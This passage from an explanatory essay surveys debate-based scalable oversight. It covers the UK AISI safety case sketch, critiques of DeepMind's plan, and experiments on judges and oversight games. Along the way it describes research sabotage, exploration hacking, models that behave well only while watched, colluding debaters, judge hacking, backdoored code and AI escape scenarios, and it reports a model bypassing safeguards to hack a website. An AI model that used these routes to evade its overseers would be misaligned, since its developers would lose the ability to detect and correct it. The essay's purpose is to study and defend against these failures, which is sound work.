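- If AI develops quickly, Gemini models of the near future could themselves drive AI research, so those models need to be aligned.

These reasons follow from the 2025 plan. If AI capabilities improve without large jumps, today's models are useful for testing, and if powerful systems could arrive by 2030, methods that developers can use immediately are more valuable.

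The team continues to work on amplified oversight, mainly through debate experiments, in the hope of aligning superhuman systems. It also counts MONA as part of this work, although when Google DeepMind (2025) announced the 2025 plan, it had described MONA as a way to build AI systems that are easier to understand.

A month after the summary, the team published some of its debate experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The researchers trained a Gemini model on math problems with a weaker model as the judge. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% when the judge had no critic and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. Debate therefore produced about 45% of the improvement that checking answers with a program did. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, because without a limit it learned to win almost every debate by writing at length.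 They acknowledge that the limit also keeps it from explaining complicated flaws clearly.

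## Researchers who changed employers, and the debate safety case at the UK AI Security Institute

Jan Leike, who led the 2018 proposal for recursive reward modeling, left DeepMind for OpenAI, where he continued his work on oversight. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, left DeepMind for the British government's AI Security Institute and kept writing papers with his former colleagues. His move also led to a 2025 outline of how a developer could use debate to argue that an AI system is safe.

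### Leike's moves to OpenAI and Anthropic

Leike had worked at DeepMind for four years when he joined OpenAI in early 2021. In his 2023 interview with Filan, he described a new team he led there with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Their goal was to work out within four years how to align superintelligent AI, and OpenAI had promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. They planned to train an AI system of roughly human ability to do alignment research. Leike now mentioned recursive reward modeling as one of several ways to check such a system's work, alongside debate and amplification.

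At OpenAI, Leike co-wrote the paper on the 2021 book-summary experiment, which was close to recursive reward modeling. Irving, at DeepMind, co-wrote the papers on all three language-model experiments of 2022, none of which tested the recursion. Debate later became DeepMind's main approach to oversight.

The author lists are consistent with each man taking his preferred method with him, but they don't prove it. Language models had also become good enough to hold debates, so DeepMind might have turned to debate even if Leike had stayed.

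Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, according to Wikipedia's *Jan Leike*, and now co-leads its Alignment Science team. He still works on training AI systems for tasks that people find hard to evaluate.

### Irving's move to the UK institute

Irving led a team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, according to his biography on the website of the research organization LawZero. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that he left DeepMind in December 2023, a month after the paper on doubly efficient debate appeared. He started at the UK institute in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist.

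In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that he joined partly because he thought coordination was important and under-resourced. He expected to give up technical safety research and advise on policy, because he thought most of the research he cared about needed an AI company's models and computing power. He now calls that belief "a bad take" and thinks safety teams inside companies consider too few strategies. He reached this view after leaving DeepMind, so treating it as his reason for leaving would be a guess.

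Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras stayed at DeepMind but kept working with Irving on debate theory, first on prover-estimator debate and then on *Debate is efficient with your time*, published in February 2026. Simon Marshall, also of the UK institute, joined them for the second paper. Rohin Shah and Zachary Kenton, who worked on DeepMind's debate experiments and safety plan, were also still at the company in 2026. DeepMind continued to run experiments, while Irving's new colleagues studied what a developer would have to prove before relying on debate.

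### The deployment the safety case imagines

In May 2025, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving published UK AISI's sketch of a safety case based on debate. A sketch sets out an argument that a developer might one day make and marks where the evidence is missing. Earlier sketches argued that an AI system was too weak to do serious harm, or that outside controls would stop it. Buhl and colleagues instead wanted to show that a system capable of serious harm wouldn't cause it.

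They imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman language model for its own research. The model runs as two separate copies:

- An adviser discusses research plans with the developers. It can't run code, and the company monitors its conversations.
- An agent does research in a datacenter with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for a fixed time such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacenter.

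Each run of the agent would replace one or two weeks of human work. The questions concern AI research and exclude value judgments, partly because Buhl and her co-authors expect people to have fewer systematic biases about technical matters. The sketch focuses on research sabotage by the agent, such as faking data or hiding bugs in code. A full safety case would also have to cover the adviser, malicious code in the agent's results, and an escape from the datacenter.

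### Four claims and their evidence

The developer would train the model with a protocol such as prover-estimator debate, then defend four claims. In the table, "correct play" means that neither debater could get noticeably more reward by changing its strategy.

| Claim | Support in 2025 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Training has produced correct play | Much simpler games of this kind are quick to solve | Whether ordinary training gets there, and whether the model holds back |
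| With correct play, wrong answers are rare | Theoretical arguments for debate | Obfuscated arguments, stability, and systematic errors by judges |
| Wrong answers stay rare while the system is in use | A simple argument from continued training | Whether the company has set up the retraining properly |
| Such rare errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome | A simple calculation, once its inputs are known | How many bad actions sabotage takes, and whether separate runs can coordinate |

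A developer can't directly check that wrong answers are rare, because people can't judge many of the answers. Buhl and her co-authors therefore compare debate with an ideal process that would take far too much computation to run. It would construct every possible argument and counterargument and ask a simulated human judge about each line of debate. The developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process's answers are mostly true.

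Obfuscated arguments could make debate give different answers from the full process, because only the full process would expose their flaws. The full process could also be wrong, either because of human bias or because a debater uses the same word in different senses in different subclaims. For example, a debater might call a program "safe" in one subclaim, meaning that it doesn't crash, and "safe" in another, meaning that it doesn't leak data. A judge who sees only one of these subclaims won't notice that the conclusion doesn't follow. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, which can expose this trick.

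Buhl and her co-authors didn't think anyone could make a strong case with the methods of 2025. They had no evidence that real arguments are stable, and they expected getting reliable human judgments to be among the hardest parts. Progress since then has been mostly theoretical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented instance of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production.

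### Why debate needs adequate exploration

Training can reinforce only what a model tries. In exploration hacking, a model avoids strategies that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce them. For example, when the model plays Bob, it might never use a counterargument that exposes a kind of error it makes when it plays Alice. Training would then level off and seem complete, even though the model could play better.

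The safety case therefore needs evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward. One proposed test is to keep Alice's strategy fixed and train Bob further. If her reward falls sharply, Bob had been missing good counterarguments. But if Bob kept holding back, her reward wouldn't change, so this test can't rule out exploration hacking.

Buhl and her co-authors call this a major gap and expect closing it to require new ways of looking inside models. They still prefer this problem to detecting whether a model is secretly plotting, because missed reward is easier to define. However, finding every high-reward strategy helps only if the judges reward the right answers.

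### Why training has to continue during use

A model that plays well in training may behave differently in new situations, or may have behaved well only because it was in training. In the sketch, every answer and action during use therefore goes through a debate, and the company regularly retrains the model on the results. As an extra check, a version of the model trained for this purpose debates each finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

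Suppose that a single decision can cause a loss of at most L, that the company retrains after every k decisions, and that the system makes T decisions in total. ε is the share of wrong answers that remains after debate training. The sketch suggests that, compared with a fully aligned system, the total loss is at most on the order of

L × k × √T + L × ε × T.

Dividing by T gives the average loss per decision:

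L × k / √T + L × ε.

The k/√T part shrinks as the system keeps training. If k is 100, that part falls from 0.1 after a million decisions to 0.01 after 100 million, ignoring constant factors. The ε part stays the same. Continued training can correct changes in the model's behavior, but it can't remove errors that the judges reward.

### Why the use has to tolerate errors

Debate training would limit how often the system makes errors, but not how serious they are. Buhl and her co-authors therefore assume that every error does as much harm as possible, and restrict their safety case sketch to uses where serious harm requires many bad actions.

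Suppose, with invented numbers, that each run has 1,000 actions, that 0.1% of actions are bad, and that sabotage takes five bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, about 0.4% of runs contain five or more. But an agent could take five bad actions in every fifth run and none in the others, which would put 20% of runs at risk at the same average error rate. The developer therefore also has to show that errors don't cluster.

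Resetting the datacenter is meant to stop one run from coordinating with the next. According to the sketch, the agent might still interfere with the reset, or runs might act alike without communicating because they use the same model.

The argument also depends on the datacenter being isolated. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that an OpenAI model bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website. The report, which became public in September 2026, shows that developers can't take isolation for granted, though it doesn't concern a fully offline datacenter.

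The sketch wouldn't apply to the most dangerous superhuman systems, because a single error might cause a disaster. Buhl and her co-authors suggest generating many possible actions and debating them before the system takes any, but they are far from confident that this would work. They also think early, carefully confined systems could do alignment research that makes later systems safer.

### Objections to the safety case

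In the sketch, a system counts as honest if it gives correct answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an honest debater can still reveal information during the debate that it shouldn't. Buhl and her co-authors had also listed the gap between honesty and alignment as an open problem.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally. In industries where failures can kill people, developers use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, but alignment researchers tend to use them to justify a system that already exists. The debate sketch avoids part of this criticism because the company restricts how the system may be used from the start and keeps training it afterward, though the sketch works through only one of the dangers it identifies.

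### The institute's later work and funding

The UK institute continued to work on problems from the sketch. Irving published a post in May 2025 on "unexploitable search", which aims to stop an AI system from misusing choices that its task leaves open. The idea had appeared in the sketch as a way to deal with errors that look harmless individually but add up to serious harm.

In June 2025, Irving and Marshall argued that a proof about checking AI systems is relevant to safety only if it still holds when the computation can consult a black box, such as human judgment. Chen and colleagues started from this requirement when they tried to do without a second debater. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the same model of human judgment to design a new debate protocol.

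The 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues addresses how much human judgment debate requires, but not the sketch's gaps on exploration or obfuscated arguments. It shows that choosing at random which parts of a debate to read doesn't reduce how much the judge has to read in the most important case.

The institute also funds outside researchers through its Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) lists grants of up to £1 million per project and £5 million in cloud computing credits. Irving wrote that the project had received more than 800 applications. He considered about 100 very promising, which left a funding gap of £13 million to £17 million.

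In February 2026, AISI announced that it was funding 60 projects and that total funding had reached £27 million. The money covers research on control and interpretability as well as debate. In October 2026, the government announced an extra £120 million for the institute, which also isn't specifically for debate.

By then, several people behind the institute's debate work were leaving. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the institute's Alignment Team had joined with Timaeus, an alignment theory startup, to form a nonprofit called Sequent. Sequent has since changed its name to Resolution. Its founders include Irving and Pfau, two of the sketch's four authors, and Alex Holness-Tofts, also from the institute. Irving said he was leaving for family reasons and would remain an adviser to the institute.

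Resolution has a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs. It plans to study debate among several approaches, because its founders don't think any single approach is highly likely to succeed. Resolution warns in its announcement that debate is useless if correct play would be safe but practical training can't produce it. The founders hope that research on how neural networks learn can help determine whether training can produce correct play, a question the 2025 sketch left open.

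## Criticism of amplified oversight from outside DeepMind

Reviewers outside DeepMind welcomed the 2025 safety plan, but the one who wrote the most detailed review doubted that amplified oversight would work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised DeepMind in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), for being honest about misalignment. He compared the AI industry to a carmaker reporting that some of its new trucks speed a little when they think nobody is watching. He was perplexed that such statements drew so little attention.

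Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reviewed the plan at length in *On Google's Safety Plan*. He praised DeepMind for publishing it and stating its assumptions, but he expects amplified oversight to break down at some level of AI ability, and he sees the only open question as how high that level is.

### The definition and the method

Amplified oversight is defined as requiring feedback as good as that of a person who understood all of an AI system's reasons, and Mowshowitz doesn't see how this could be achieved. He argues that language models rely on so many correlations that nobody could write them all down, and that people might not understand the real reasons even if they had them. The main method in DeepMind's plan has two copies of a model point out each other's flaws, which he considers a much lower standard.

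He is right that a debate won't give the judge all the reasons. But the definition describes how good the feedback should be, and a judge can sometimes reach the right verdict without knowing everything. A lawyer who sees the one clause that ruins a contract will reject it, just as a lawyer who had studied every page would. A contract in which the critic finds nothing wrong is harder to judge, because the judge has to trust that it has no flaws.

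### A model that behaves well only while someone is judging it

Mowshowitz calls amplified oversight a plan for detecting misalignment, not for aligning a model. Developers would then train the model until the overseer could no longer detect any misalignment, and he worries that this would only teach the model to look aligned.

Suppose two models give the same outputs in every situation that anyone judges, but one shares its developers' goals and the other is waiting for a chance to act unobserved. Both earn the same rewards, so training doesn't favor the first. A more accurate judge wouldn't help, because the outputs it sees from the second model really are good.

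Shah and colleagues concede much of this, which is why their plan adds robust training and monitoring. Mowshowitz thinks the problem of new situations is mostly unsolvable. He also asks why a judge that missed a problem in training would catch it later. He does see one advantage at that stage, since a judge that can't evaluate an action properly may still notice something suspicious and ask for help.

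An overseer could examine the model's reasoning as well as its outputs. But Mowshowitz warns that if developers train on what they find in the reasoning, the model may learn to hide it. The plan contains a similar warning.

In DeepMind's August 2026 paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers instructed a model to behave in a misaligned way and then trained it on math problems with a weaker AI judge. The model's accuracy rose despite the instruction, and it peaked higher with debate than without it. However, this misbehavior presumably affected the model's answers, so training could correct it. The judge would have nothing to penalize in a model that answered well whenever it was judged.

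This objection holds against amplified oversight used alone. The disagreement is about whether the plan's other defenses make up for this weakness.

### Copies that cooperate or share a blind spot

Mowshowitz objects that the two copies of a model in a debate may collude, and he thinks developers should assume that copies of a sufficiently capable model can coordinate invisibly.

The rewards in a debate discourage Alice, who writes the answer, and Bob, the critic, from cooperating. In DeepMind's 2026 experiment, the judge gave eight verdicts on each answer. If six favored Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Any attempt to expose a mistake earns Bob more than keeping quiet about it, so training should break up cooperation unless he almost never makes such an attempt. This exception is called exploration hacking, and the UK safety case raises it as a concern.

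Copies can also share a blind spot without cooperating. If neither notices a mistake, Bob can't expose it, however large the reward.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured this problem in panels of AI judges. On one test, the errors of copies of a single Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that the copies always failed together. For MiniMax models, the correlations were 0.66 to 0.71. By a standard formula, nine votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.05 independent votes, and nine with a correlation of 0.68 are worth about 1.4.

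Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independent judges would have. These panels were made up of judges, not debaters. The judges all received the same prompt, so different prompts might help. People may add more variety, since Shi and colleagues found that people's errors overlapped less with the errors of two AI models than the two models' errors overlapped with each other.

Shared blind spots are therefore a better-documented problem than collusion, and one that competition between the debaters doesn't solve.

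### Persuasion and the judge's resistance to it

If AI systems become more persuasive faster than people learn to resist them, a judge's verdict will depend less and less on the truth. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters, even when the debaters chose their topics, did research in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. They were also about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

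These conversations resembled consultancy more than debate, because no equally skilled opponent could expose a misleading argument. The AI's advantage also seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. This supports DeepMind's decision to limit its critic to 150 words.

Debate would be safer if models argued better for the truth. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models are more persuasive when they defend a position they already hold. But that position can be false, so the finding doesn't show that models argue better for the truth. The questions in the experiment also had no correct answers, and the judge was itself a model.

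The best recent evidence about human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In its experiments, 507 people judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI consultant made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

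Each question had two possible answers, so debate raised people's accuracy from below chance to slightly above it. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain (from 50.6% to 58.4%) wasn't statistically significant. Combining several people's answers by weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Discussion among judges was riskier. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. The pattern reversed in more varied panels.

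Mowshowitz proposed a harder test, in which people who have never learned to program evaluate code with AI help. Shah and colleagues had already cited a very similar experiment, which had mostly negative results. The evidence so far shows that debate protects people better than one-sided advice does, but it doesn't show that this protection will last as debaters improve.

### Four games between overseers and stronger models

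In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and three co-authors at MIT tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. They had language models play four games. The overseer is called the Guard, and the model that tries to defeat oversight is called Houdini.

Each model received two Elo scores per game, one for its results as Guard and one for its results as Houdini. If these scores are E_G and E_H, the Guard should win with probability

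1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The researchers then compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between chatbots' answers. A model rated 400 points higher than another should win about 10 of 11 comparisons between them.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" uses trends in how models perform in oversight games to estimate how well a Guard, the overseeing model, could oversee a Houdini, the model trying to evade oversight, rated 400 Elo points higher. The Guard can first oversee a slightly stronger model, which then serves as the next Guard, but oversight has to succeed at every step.

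| Game | Guard | Houdini | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | A judge who picks between two answers | The debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers looking for a hidden enemy | The hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looking for hidden functions in a program | A programmer who inserts one | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor trying to contain an AI | The AI trying to escape | 9.4% |

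Debate's lead is misleading because a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The judge's estimated success rate at this gap is therefore barely above chance.

The trends are more encouraging. As general ability rose, models became better judges on three of the four debate datasets but not better at defeating the judge. In Backdoor Code, stronger models gained more as attackers than as reviewers because more of their backdoors worked. The working backdoors were no harder to detect.

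The weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so the 400-point figures extend the trends beyond the data. The debates used 20 questions from each dataset, and the researchers did not study debaters who cooperate.

Engels and colleagues also did not train models for the games. They told models to play a role and counted who won. In training, a model makes many attempts and learns from every reward, which can make oversight easier or harder. Suppose a judge is right 52% of the time and its errors are random. Correct answers earn slightly more reward on average than wrong ones, so training can favor correct answers. But if one style of wrong answer always fools the judge, training will favor that style, even if it was rare when the judge's accuracy was measured.

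### Whether AI judges keep up during training

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on grade-school math problems, using a fixed AI judge's estimate of whether each answer was correct as the reward. The judge was not given the correct answers. The table shows how the smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, did on new problems after 150 training steps with three judges from the same family.

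| Judge's size | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Some of the mistakes the judges accepted were simple. The largest judge approved a fluent solution from the other model whose last step added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

Wang also asked whether a judge's own quality matters more than its lead over the model it judges. In one comparison, the judge with the larger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner, apparently because it was the worse judge. If this holds more widely, developers can't rely on keeping the judge's lead constant. But the study covered only 12 pairs of small models, too few to separate the effect of a judge's quality from that of its lead, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the model they judged.

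DeepMind's 2026 experiment is closer to the case that matters, because the model overtook its judge during training. Without a critic, the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but its performance held up much longer with debate. A weaker judge was fooled sooner, but another round of debate made up for this. The researchers still think that models will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

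They also suggest why Wells and colleagues got a less favorable result, in which the critic learned to exploit the judge. That team's model could already solve most of its problems before training, so it had less to learn about mathematics.

Debate may not suit the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI consultants work through their disagreements step by step instead of competing. For one pair of consultants, the weakest judge did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, but stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A judge who relies on the consultants' agreement is also more likely to accept any error they share.

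Some failures are hard for a judge to notice unless it could solve the problem itself. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used AI judges to look for solutions that reach the right answer through a shortcut, such as finding a number by repeatedly halving a range instead of doing the required analysis. The judges missed shortcuts on problems beyond their own ability. They also disagreed with each other. In a sample of 300 solutions, Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26%, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. Checking individual steps didn't fix these failures, because a shortcut may contain no wrong step.

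Mowshowitz suggests giving the judge far more computing power than the model it oversees. This could help a judge that needs more time to check an answer, but not one that lacks the necessary knowledge or shares the model's blind spots.

### The assumption of gradual progress

Mowshowitz finds the plan's assumption of gradual progress frightening. He thinks GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already looked like fairly large jumps from the outside, and he expects bigger ones once AI systems speed up AI research. Even if abilities improve smoothly, behavior may change suddenly when a new strategy starts to work.

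A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On Google's Safety Plan* replied that a release can look like a jump to users even though developers saw steady progress. The commenter added that steady progress can be very fast and that the assumption of steady progress could be wrong. Shah and colleagues call threshold effects the strongest argument against that assumption, and they don't claim that their methods would still work after a sudden leap to AI that outperforms people at all economic work.

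Gradual progress may also not be enough. The formula from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* shows when dividing a 400-point gap into smaller steps helps. This example assumes that Guards and Houdinis both gain one point in the game for each point of general ability.

| Number of steps | Success if Guards lead by 400 points at equal ability | Success if the game is even at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
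| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |

Smaller steps make each game easier for the Guard, the overseer, but it has to win every game. Smaller steps therefore help only if the game already favors the overseer. DeepMind's idea of using each generation of AI to judge the next needs both small steps between generations and a form of oversight that gives the overseer an advantage.

There is some reason to hope for such an advantage. A more capable model can be better at finding situations where it misbehaves, and developers could use these to train its successor more thoroughly. Nobody yet knows whether this outweighs the errors that each generation passes to the next.

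### A research agenda without conditions for stopping

Mowshowitz wants companies to plan for a sudden jump before it happens. They would have to decide who can raise the alarm, when that person must do so and what happens next. He thinks only strong advance commitments would withstand the pressure to continue.

An earlier critique, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, is about the first version of the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. That version described five levels of security measures and four levels of deployment measures, but didn't tie them to particular test results. It often used the word "aim" and never "commit". DeepMind has since revised the framework.

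Shah and colleagues call their 2025 plan a research agenda with many unsolved problems, so it would be unfair to fault it for lacking a stopping rule as if it were a finished safety procedure. But a list of promising methods doesn't cover what a developer should do if a powerful model is ready before the methods are.

A stopping rule could use measures from recent experiments. Elasky and colleagues propose checking before deployment whether the critic recognizes wrong answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. In its 2026 experiment, DeepMind tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers throughout training. A developer could set a minimum for either measure and pause training if it fell below that level. Both measures need problems with known answers, so the developer would also have to show that a judge who passes these tests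 remains reliable on problems nobody can check.
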